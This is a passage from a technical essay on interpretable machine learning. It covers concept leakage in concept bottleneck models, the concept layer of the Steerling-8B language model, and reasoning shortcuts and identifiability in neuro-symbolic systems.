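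A correction changes the model's answer, but it doesn't show what causes the disease. Swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, and correcting the value for swelling can still improve the grade because f treats it as evidence. This is enough for the test of use, and the experiments are some of the most direct evidence available that a network's answer depends on a named concept. We still need to explain why one model did worse when someone corrected its concept values.

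### Leakage

Imagine a network that has to tell crows from gulls, with "has wings" as one of its concepts. Every bird in the data has wings, so this concept can't help. But suppose g gives it a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.99 for gulls, and f computes

```
score for "gull" = 100 × (value − 0.95)
```

The score is −4 for a crow and 4 for a gull, which σ converts to probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 that the bird is a gull. The network is almost always right, using a concept whose meaning does not distinguish crows from gulls. An observer who reads any value above 0.5 as "yes" would find the concept correct for every bird.

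Joint training favors this. By the usual measure, giving a value p to a concept that is present produces an error of −ln p. If g gave every bird 0.99, the concept error would be 0.01, but f would have to guess between two equally common species, for an error of ln 2, or 0.69. With the leak, the concept error averages 0.05 and the answer error is only 0.02. The leaking network therefore has the lower total error whenever λ is below about 16, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds. Bringing the two values closer together and making f steeper to distinguish them would reduce the error further.

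Leakage can also make a true correction produce a wrong prediction. Someone who knows that crows have wings may change the wing value from 0.91 to 1. The score rises to 5, and the network now calls the crow a gull. Something similar could explain why the joint model got worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its knee concepts, which they found were poorly aligned with the true ones.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, attributed the faults they found in such models to the flexibility of soft values, which can lie anywhere between no and yes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this clearly with an artificial dataset whose concepts had no connection with the answer, so a model that used only the concepts should have done no better than guessing. With soft values, the model was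 still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

Leakage is sometimes visible in the concept values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses a task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least one of them is present. Leakage gave the first concept's values more structure than a yes or no needs. In the bird example, a chart of the values for "has wings" would show two clusters instead of the expected one.

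A network can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced predicted concepts back to the X-rays and bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the images. These tracing methods have faults, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment with unrelated concepts. But the labels make the finding plausible. If every crow is labelled black-winged, a network that recognises crows by their beaks can predict black wings without using the wings.

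### Remedies and their costs

Rounding every value fixes this by giving the crow and the gull the same value for "has wings", but it also discards real uncertainty. If a leaf hides the beak, 0.5 is a reasonable value for "hooked beak", and rounding turns it into a definite yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of this information by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off and rounding the values each time, so an uncertain concept comes out as yes in some runs and no in others. This improved accuracy on data with ambiguous concepts without bringing back the leak, but made no difference on a task with handwritten digits.

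Rounding may not be enough either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Eight such values have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. But a rounded value for a labelled concept can contribute to such a code only by being wrong for some birds, and checking it against the labels would reveal those errors. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that making the concepts uncorrelated doesn't stop a single value from encoding several things.

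The usual training ensures that one can predict a concept from its unit, but not that the unit contains no other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by also predicting the unit's value from the concept. "Has wings" is true of both crows and gulls, so the predicted value is the same for both, and training can penalise any departure from it. A model trained this way loses any accuracy it gained from the unit having different values for crows and gulls.

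That loss can be serious if the list of concepts is incomplete, as most lists are. Leakage can be defended because it supplies what the list lacks, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it. A more open solution is to add an unnamed channel that carries other information from the input to the answer. But Koh and colleagues point out that this prevents users from cleanly changing a single concept. If someone changes "black wings" to "white wings", the extra channel may still indicate black ones.

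Concept embedding models, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single value. The network computes one list for the concept's presence and another for its absence, and mixes them according to the concept's probability. This leaves room for details and helps recover accuracy, but the lists depend on the input. "Wings present" might be (1, 0.2) for a crow and (1, 0.8) for a gull. Setting the probability to 1 doesn't remove that difference, so f can still use it to identify the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* counts these models among those that leak.

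### Where a language model's concepts come from

Radiologists already had a list of what to look for in a knee, but no such list exists for everything people write about, so researchers have used language models to produce lists of concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built concept layers for classifying and generating text. An earlier design used GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text, but theirs doesn't need those labels and can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts. They used ChatGPT to define concepts for each task, such as sport and business for a collection of news articles, so each list suits one kind of text and would be too narrow for a general model.

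The company Guide Labs (2026), in *Steerling-8B*, announced a general language model with 8 billion parameters that had a concept layer from the beginning of its training. A technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June 2026. The figures for this model below are the developer's own, apart from a few simple calculations. Guide Labs made the list of concepts in four steps:

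1. A language model gave short tags to 44 million passages from web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Guide Labs grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity and discarded about 17,000 that didn't hang together.
3. A language model named the remaining clusters and helped to merge near-duplicates. With about 130 additional labels, mostly for tone and for references to groups of people, the final list had 33,732 concepts.
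4. A smaller model, trained on these examples, labelled the 11 billion passages in the training data.

Typical entries are "Mindfulness and relaxation" and "Careers in sales and support". These are topics that a passage can be about but not be an instance of, whereas Brachman's Concepts are descriptions that things can satisfy.

Guide Labs checked whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators looked at words typical of 100 concepts, without seeing the names, and found a recognisable concept in 55% of their judgments and no clear concept in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated how well various names fitted the words, on a scale from 1 to 5. Names written by the language model averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. So the names mostly describe the word lists well, but these checks don't show whether the model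 uses the concepts as their names suggest.

### How much passes through the named concepts?

Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after all the ordinary layers, just before the model converts its last activation to token scores. It splits that activation into three parts: a sum of directions for named concepts, a sum of directions for about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels, and whatever is left (the residual).

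The toy layer with three units shows how this works. The activation for a dog in a room was (3, 3, 0). Suppose that the named concept "dogs" contributes (1, 2, 2), an unnamed concept contributes (1.8, 0.9, −1.8), and the residual is (0.2, 0.1, −0.2). If the score for the word "bark" is the sum of the first two numbers, it splits exactly:

| Part | Contribution to "bark" |
|---|---|
| Named concept | 3.0 |
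| Unnamed concept | 2.7 |
| Residual | 0.3 |
| Total | 6.0 |

Guide Labs would report that 95% of this prediction comes from the concept layer, because its measure includes both kinds of concept, even though the named concept contributes only half. For Steerling-8B, the release announcement puts the concept layer's share at over 84%, and the technical report gives 87.6% for the final version. The share that comes from named concepts can't be higher than these figures and could be much lower.

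The unnamed concepts can be meaningful. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports one for British spelling and another for "you" in six languages. But someone has to work out after training what each one means, as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

The layer removes no information from the original activation, because the residual contains everything the concepts miss and the three parts always add up to the original. Guide Labs therefore overstates the layer's effect in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* when it claims that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". During training, Guide Labs sometimes dropped the residual to make the model rely on it less, and removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without any residual scored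 about 31% on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, compared with 36% for the same model with one. Guide Labs decided this loss was too large and kept the residual.

A participant in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* objected that training the concept values to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The exact split partly answers this objection, because a named concept's direct contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. But the split doesn't show that the concept is named correctly. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains information about gender. Its contribution could be calculated just as exactly, but its name would be misleading.

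To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concept values with the labelled ones during the main training run. In a small-scale test, phasing this out completely didn't hurt benchmark scores, but the match between the concepts' names and the words they promote fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a 5-point scale. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs phased it out only in a final stage of training, and the match stayed at about 3.8.

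A concept layer's position limits what it can explain. In Koh and colleagues' models, f computes the answer from the concepts. In Steerling-8B, the concepts come after all the ordinary layers, and only the conversion to token scores remains. For the question about the animal that spins webs, the model may already have gone from "spider" to "eight" by then, and the concept layer might show only something about numbers or anatomy. The layer can show which topics favour the next word, but it may miss intermediate steps.

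### Steering through a built-in concept

Each named concept in Steerling-8B has its own direction, so strengthening that direction should make the model write about the concept. This worked poorly after the main training run. Roughly a third of the concepts Guide Labs tested never became active, however much it strengthened their directions. Steering scored 1.02 and asking the model for the concept scored 1.16, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text.

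Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. It added a concept's direction at chosen places in a text and rewarded the model for activating the concept there and for favouring words associated with it. Steering then scored 1.15, about the same as asking had scored earlier. This training helps control the model, but the score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses its concepts, because the developers taught the response directly. The model might react to a strengthened concept without relying on it in ordinary text.

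### Comparisons with ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size on seven benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics. The last column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
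| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs stresses that the other models used at least twice as much computing power in training, and in some cases 16 times as much. Steerling-8B's lead over the two weakest depends entirely on GSM8K, where its score rose from 14 to 44 after a final stage of training with more mathematics. All four ordinary models date from 2023 or 2024. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but the models differ in too many other ways to determine how much the layer reduces performance.

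Measuring how a concept layer affects performance requires training the same model with and without it. Guide Labs did this with smaller models and concluded that the layer reduces performance only slightly, and that the loss doesn't grow with model size. This comparison is more convincing than the benchmark table, though the largest of these runs used about 1/250 as much computation as Steerling-8B. Outsiders can examine the finished model, but they can't easily repeat the comparison because Guide Labs didn't release the training code.

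### What a built-in layer adds on the five tests

In a built-in concept layer, each named concept is assigned to the same unit in every training run. Sparse autoencoder latents often lack that stability. Correcting the concept values shows that the predictions of Koh and colleagues' models also depend on the concepts, at least when training gives the concept labels enough weight. A built-in layer has no special advantage in making a concept independent of its label. The name is chosen first and training only encourages the unit to fit it, so an observer still has to check for leakage.

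These models do much worse on structure. In the bird model, f is a single linear layer, so one can read from its weights that black wings count in favour of a crow. But the attributes form a flat list. When Koh and colleagues corrected a wing colour, they had to specify that "red wings" and "black wings" are answers to the same question. Guide Labs arranged its concepts in a library classification up to nine levels deep, but only to survey and evaluate the list. The model adds up its concepts without using the classification. Some newer designs try to go beyond a flat list. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses a hierarchy of bottlenecks, *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses relations, and others use logical rules to govern the concepts.

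Independence from denotation is harder still, because a concept's value indicates what is present in an input. A value of 0.97 for "black wings" describes the bird in the photograph, whereas a KL-ONE user could write the description "a crow with white wings" without claiming that there was one. Someone could enter the values for such a crow by hand, but f would still output a species, as if they described an actual bird. Topics in a language model are a little more flexible, since a passage can be about unicorns even though none exist. Like probes, neither kind of model can reliably separate concepts that always occur together, because such concepts get identical labels.

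## Do logical rules fix what learned symbols mean?

The concepts in concept bottleneck models have names but very little structure connecting them. Neuro-symbolic systems supply that structure by combining a neural network with hand-written logical rules. The rules specify how the symbols relate to each other, and the network learns which inputs each symbol applies to. This division of labour is the closest learned systems have come to Brachman's design.

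The training data usually has labels for the final answers but not for the symbols. For example, it may record that a driver stopped, but not whether the reason was a pedestrian or a red light. The rules are meant to make up for the missing labels, but they may not. If cars must stop for pedestrians and red lights, a network that reasons through these two symbols may always stop at the right time without having learned to recognise both.

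### A symbol with a network behind it

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview that they revised in August 2026, describe the main designs. One of them, the Logic Tensor Network, has a grounding function that gives every symbol a numerical counterpart. The name of an individual, such as Fido, gets a list of numbers (a tensor), which could come from a photograph. A predicate such as Dog gets a network that takes the list and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. The logical words become arithmetic, for instance:

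```
not A         =  1 − A
A and B       =  A × B
if A then B   =  1 − A + A × B
```

Suppose the Dog network returns 0.9 for Fido and the Animal network returns 0.2. The rule "if Fido is a dog, then Fido is an animal" then has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Training adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible over all the examples, in this case by raising the Animal value or lowering the Dog value.

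DeepProbLog, another design, extends the logic programming language Prolog. In its best-known task, the system sees two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. In words, the program is:

```
The sum of images X and Y is Z if
    X shows the digit M,
    Y shows the digit N,
    and Z = M + N.
```

A network assigns each image a probability for each digit. Suppose it assigns the first image 0.8 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 9, and the second 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 0. The sum is 9 if the digits are 4 and 5, which has probability 0.72, or 9 and 0, which has probability 0.02, so DeepProbLog gives the answer 9 a probability of 0.74. If 9 is correct, training adjusts the network to raise this probability, without using labels for the individual digits.

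In both designs, the formal object consists of a symbol and the rules it occurs in, and the network determines what the symbol denotes. For example, Prolog's arithmetic fixes how 4 behaves in a sum, while the network determines which images count as a 4. This is much like Woods's procedural semantics, in which a finite procedure determines whether a symbol applies.

The symbols are largely independent of what they denote. Someone can define a unicorn as a horse with a horn, using symbols for "horse" and "horn" that the system has already learned, without showing it a unicorn or claiming that one exists. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" can also be separate symbols with separate rules, even if they denote the same creatures. The systems are weaker on structure because, like plain logic, they don't mark which rules define a concept and which merely happen to hold.

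The rules are also limited in what they can mention. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, points out that most languages of this kind fix a finite list of objects in advance. In full first-order logic, one can state that Bob has a friend without identifying the friend, even if the friend is not on such a list. Woods wanted to be able to refer to the wrench that someone needs in the same way, without specifying a particular wrench.

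Some neuro-symbolic systems use their rules only during training. The Semantic Loss, for example, penalises a network for breaking the rules, but the trained network answers without using them. Someone who reads the rules learns what the builders wanted, but has to check separately whether the network follows them.

### Is it worth writing the knowledge down?

Brachman has returned to the case for explicit symbols with Hector Levesque, his collaborator on Krypton. In their 2022 book *Machines like Us*, they argue that a machine needs common sense to cope with situations its training didn't cover, and that common sense should come from reasoning with knowledge stored as symbols. People could then ask the machine for its reasons and correct it by telling it something. Belle finds a similar argument in the work of John McCarthy, who thought that outside observers could understand a logical representation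 and improve the system's behaviour by making statements to it.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, argue for keeping written records of what AI agents learn. Owners replace today's agents within months, and what an agent has learned is lost if it exists only in the model's weights. A written record can move to a different model, and people can test it or correct one entry without retraining the model. Gao and colleagues want each record to include the conditions under which it holds and where it came from.

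The case against a purely logical approach rests mainly on experience. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, remained incomplete despite a large investment, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Hand-written rules are also brittle. Smoking can cause cancer, but many smokers never get it, so the rule "smokers get cancer" is false. Belle calls such uncertainty one of the main arguments against relying on logic alone.

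Gao and colleagues reply that language models can now extract the knowledge automatically. They cite a collection of graphs built from more than 50 million documents, with over 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion links. But the links are labelled with whatever phrases the model generated, and the scheme that organises them comes afterwards. Automatic extraction solves the problem of cost, but it again produces links whose meaning nobody has stated, which was Woods's complaint.

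Neuro-symbolic systems offer a compromise. A person can write the rule for addition in a few lines without describing what a handwritten 4 looks like. Being able to read and correct the rules is still useful, provided that each symbol applies to what its name suggests.

### The right answers from the wrong symbols

Suppose a system sees two images, each a handwritten 0 or 1, and has to compute y = a XOR b, which is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. It knows this rule and gets the correct y for every training example. One possible network reads every digit correctly, and another reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

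| Digits in the images | Correct reading | Swapped reading | y from either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The second network misidentifies every digit but still gives the right answer every time, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. More data can't remove it, because the table already contains every possible pair. It is also worse than leakage, in which a concept's value can be correct but contain extra information.

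The problem grows if one network reads both images together, since it can then map each pair to a reading independently of the other pairs. An answer of 0 is compatible with the readings (0, 0) and (1, 1), and an answer of 1 with (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each of the four pairs of images has two readings that give the correct answer. Of the 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign readings to the pairs, 2⁴ = 16 are therefore always correct in their answers, and only one of these reads the digits as intended.

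Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees either one will always stop correctly, but it will report the wrong reason when it stops for a pedestrian. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also drive on during emergencies when there are people in the road.

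A network can also satisfy some rules without learning anything. *If Fido is a dog, then Fido is an animal* is completely true if the Dog network returns 0 for every input, since 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes these trivial solutions from ones that use the symbols but give them the wrong meaning. Trivial solutions are a particular risk when the rules provide most of the training signal and few examples have labels.

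### When do the rules leave a choice?

Shortcuts exist if the rules give the same answer for different combinations of concepts and the network is flexible enough to exploit this. If we replace XOR with addition, two zeros give 0 and two ones give 2, so a network that swaps the digits makes mistakes. If the same network reads each image separately, adding 0s and 1s has no shortcut.

Whether the rules fix the meanings also depends on the training examples. Suppose a system for adding digits has seen only that an image of 4 and one of 5 make 9, and that 3 and 2 make 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding two examples, 5 and 5 make 10 and 5 and 3 make 8, rules this out. The first means the 5 must be read as 5, and therefore the 4 as 4. The second then means the 3 must be read as 3, and therefore the 2 as 2.

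Marconato and colleagues give a formula for how many ways a network can assign concepts to scenes and still get every answer right, if it can assign any combination of concepts to a whole scene. If M combinations lead to the same answer, that answer contributes a factor of M to the power of M. In the driving example with three yes-or-no concepts (pedestrian, red light and green light), seven of the eight combinations mean "stop" and one means "go". If all eight occur in training, 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments always produce the right action, but only one identifies the concepts correctly. The formula counts only networks that assign a single combination to each scene.

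*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Suppose the symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 3, and the rule adds two of them and gives the remainder after dividing by 4. Adding 2 to every symbol, wrapping from 3 back to 0, changes no answer. For example, 1 and 2 become 3 and 0, and both pairs give 3. The XOR swap is the same symmetry with only two numbers. If the symbols split into groups that never occur together in a rule, each group can also have its own swaps.

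Engineers can look for such shortcuts before training a network. Marconato and colleagues describe one program that estimates how many shortcuts a task has and another that checks whether it has any. But the first program is practical only if the network reads each part of an input separately.

### How often do trained systems go wrong?

Training may not find a shortcut that exists. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often it does by training DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks until each had 30 runs with nearly optimal answers. The training data included every combination of concepts. On an XOR task with three digits, all the runs learned a shortcut. On the addition of two handwritten digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog runs learned one, compared with 83% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor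 Networks.

When the networks had to read each digit separately, the share fell to zero for every method on both tasks. This result depends on the tasks. With three digits, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere reverses the answer to the XOR question, so the swap isn't a shortcut if the same network reads all the digits, but it would still be one with two digits, where it leaves the answer unchanged.

Reading each digit separately also fails when the training data leaves out too many combinations. In the next experiment, the systems read digits this way but learned addition from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The Semantic Loss system had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

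The researchers then tried three remedies. The first, reconstruction, requires the system to redraw the image from its concepts and some information about handwriting style. The second, an entropy term, encourages the system to use all the digits about equally often. The third provides labels for some of the concepts. The table gives the F1 scores for recognising the digits, again out of 100.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Network |
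|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough for any of the systems, and even combined remedies worked badly for the Semantic Loss. The researchers suspect that its separate network for the final answer gives it too much freedom.

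Reconstruction stops a network from reading two different digits as the same one, because the symbol would then no longer determine which digit to draw. But it doesn't prevent the network from consistently swapping 0 and 1, because the system can also learn to draw a 0 for the symbol "1". The swap loses no information, so it doesn't make the reconstructions worse.

Results on real driving scenes were less extreme. The task has 21 concepts and four actions, such as stopping or turning left. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The concept score was still far from perfect, partly because some of the labels were poor, particularly those for turning left.

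These figures date from 2023, but the 2026 version of the overview suggests that the problem remains open. It lists ten remedies. Researchers had tested four of them on the driving task, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts. One remedy needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new input by its distance from these examples. In theory this can work as well as labelling everything, but only if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's activations.

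### More tasks

Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks that share the same concepts. In the 2023 experiments, all three systems scored close to zero on the digits after learning only addition from a few pairs. After learning only multiplication, DeepProbLog scored 37.6 and the other two scored between 76 and 78. When the systems had to give both the sum and the product, they all scored above 98.

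The choice of tasks matters and is easy to get wrong. In the overview's example, 4 and 5 make 9, and 3 and 2 make 5. The overview notes that asking which digit is larger leaves a shortcut, and claims that asking for the product leaves none. But if the network swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, both sums and both products stay the same, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. Settling these four digits would take all three questions: the sum, the product and which digit is larger.

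Training on tasks one after another can even undo good concepts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), DeepProbLog learned high-quality concepts for a first task but soon lost them while learning a second. It had found a shortcut that gave correct answers on the new task and on the old examples still included in its training.

### Knowing which symbols to distrust

If nobody can remove a shortcut, the system could at least be uncertain about the affected symbols. For images of a 1 and a 0, training only on XOR supports the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, so the system should give each a probability of ½. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) calculates the ideal probabilities for more complicated rules by finding all the readings that a symmetry connects and giving them equal probability.

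Many systems can't represent this uncertainty because they predict each symbol independently. If each digit is a 1 with probability ½, then each of the four readings has probability ¼, including (1, 1), which gives the wrong answer to the XOR question. So training pushes these systems to assign high probability to one reading, even though there is no evidence for that choice.

One solution, from 2024, trains several networks and rewards them for finding different interpretations of the symbols. The networks agree on a symbol if the rules and examples determine its meaning; otherwise their predictions differ, and the average is uncertain. Five to ten networks seem to be enough. A newer method, which the overview by Marconato and colleagues dates to 2026, uses a single network that fills in the symbols step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. It recognised concepts in unfamiliar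 data as well as the group of networks did, or better.

Both methods show which symbols to distrust and which concepts to label first, but neither gives a symbol the right meaning. Choosing concepts to label this way removed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary DeepProbLog-style system's uncertainty estimates, which are often uninformative.

### What can data determine without labels?

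Reasoning shortcuts are an example of a more general problem that statisticians call non-identifiability. Something is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the size and brightness of objects in pictures, are not identifiable from unlabelled data alone.

A simple case shows why. Suppose size (a) and brightness (b) vary independently and both follow the same bell curve (a normal distribution) around zero. Now consider two other quantities:

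```
u = (a + b) / √2
v = (a − b) / √2
```

Suppose the objects in a set of pictures vary in size, a, and brightness, b, and that the two vary independently and follow the same bell curve. They can be combined into two new quantities, u, which is high for large, bright objects, and v, which is high for large, dark ones. These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve, and together they determine a and b. So a model that describes each picture by u and v fits the data exactly as well as one that uses size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist for other distributions too. They also trained over 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

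The proof allows for learning separate factors, but only if something besides the data favours them. Later theorems give sufficient conditions. For example, Locatello and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, a model can separate the factors without labels by training on pairs of pictures that share some of them. Other results rely on an additional observed variable, such as the time of each observation, and require the factors to vary enough with it. These theorems typically recover the factors only up to their order and a rescaling or relabelling of each one. The model may have a unit for brightness, but someone has to find out which unit it is and whether high values mean bright or dark.

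Rules can sometimes remove this last ambiguity. A 2025 theorem by Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues assumes that each input has definite concepts, that these concepts determine the answer, and that the system can't become more certain of an answer by mixing readings that lead to different answers. Under these assumptions, if the task has no shortcut that commits to one reading, any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts.

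Another theorem, which Marconato and colleagues credit to Wang and colleagues (2023), describes how quickly this happens when one network reads all the parts of an input. It requires that two different symbols never give the same answer when each is repeated throughout the input. Addition meets this condition, because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but XOR doesn't, because two zeros and two ones both give 0. For two digits, the upper limit on the network's digit-reading errors shrinks only with the square root of its errors on the sums, so making the limit ten times smaller takes a hundred times fewer errors on the sums.

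### Guarino's objection with a network attached

Guarino objected that the structure of a representation leaves its basic symbols open to interpretation. Reasoning shortcuts make this objection precise, because one can count the interpretations that fit. In the rule for the car, "pedestrian" and "red light" have the same position, so they differ only in their English names, which the network doesn't receive as input. Marconato and colleagues warn that this is easy to overlook, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means what the programmer intended.

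But a neuro-symbolic system, unlike KL-ONE, connects its symbols to inputs and labelled answers, which can rule out interpretations that the rules alone allow. If the car's training included emergencies in which the driver passed a red light but stopped for a pedestrian, a rule covering these cases would separate the symbols for red lights and pedestrians. Guarino is right about structure alone, but adding data can leave only one interpretation that fits.

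When a system learns its rules as well as its concepts, as concept bottleneck models do, errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. Bortolotti and colleagues found in 2025 that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind, and that concept labels may produce accurate concepts without recovering the correct rules. Language models seem to have a related problem. According to the overview, when researchers asked them to invent concepts and a program for a task, the result could be highly accurate even though the concepts didn't fit their names.

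Even when the rules and data leave only one reading of a symbol, the theorems guarantee only its extension, meaning that it applies to the intended inputs, at least among inputs like those in training. If every creature in the training data has both a heart and kidneys, a network whose symbol is read as "creature with a heart" could still be detecting kidneys, as a probe could. To separate the two concepts, training would need cases in which only one of the organs is present, and a rule whose answer depends on which one it is.
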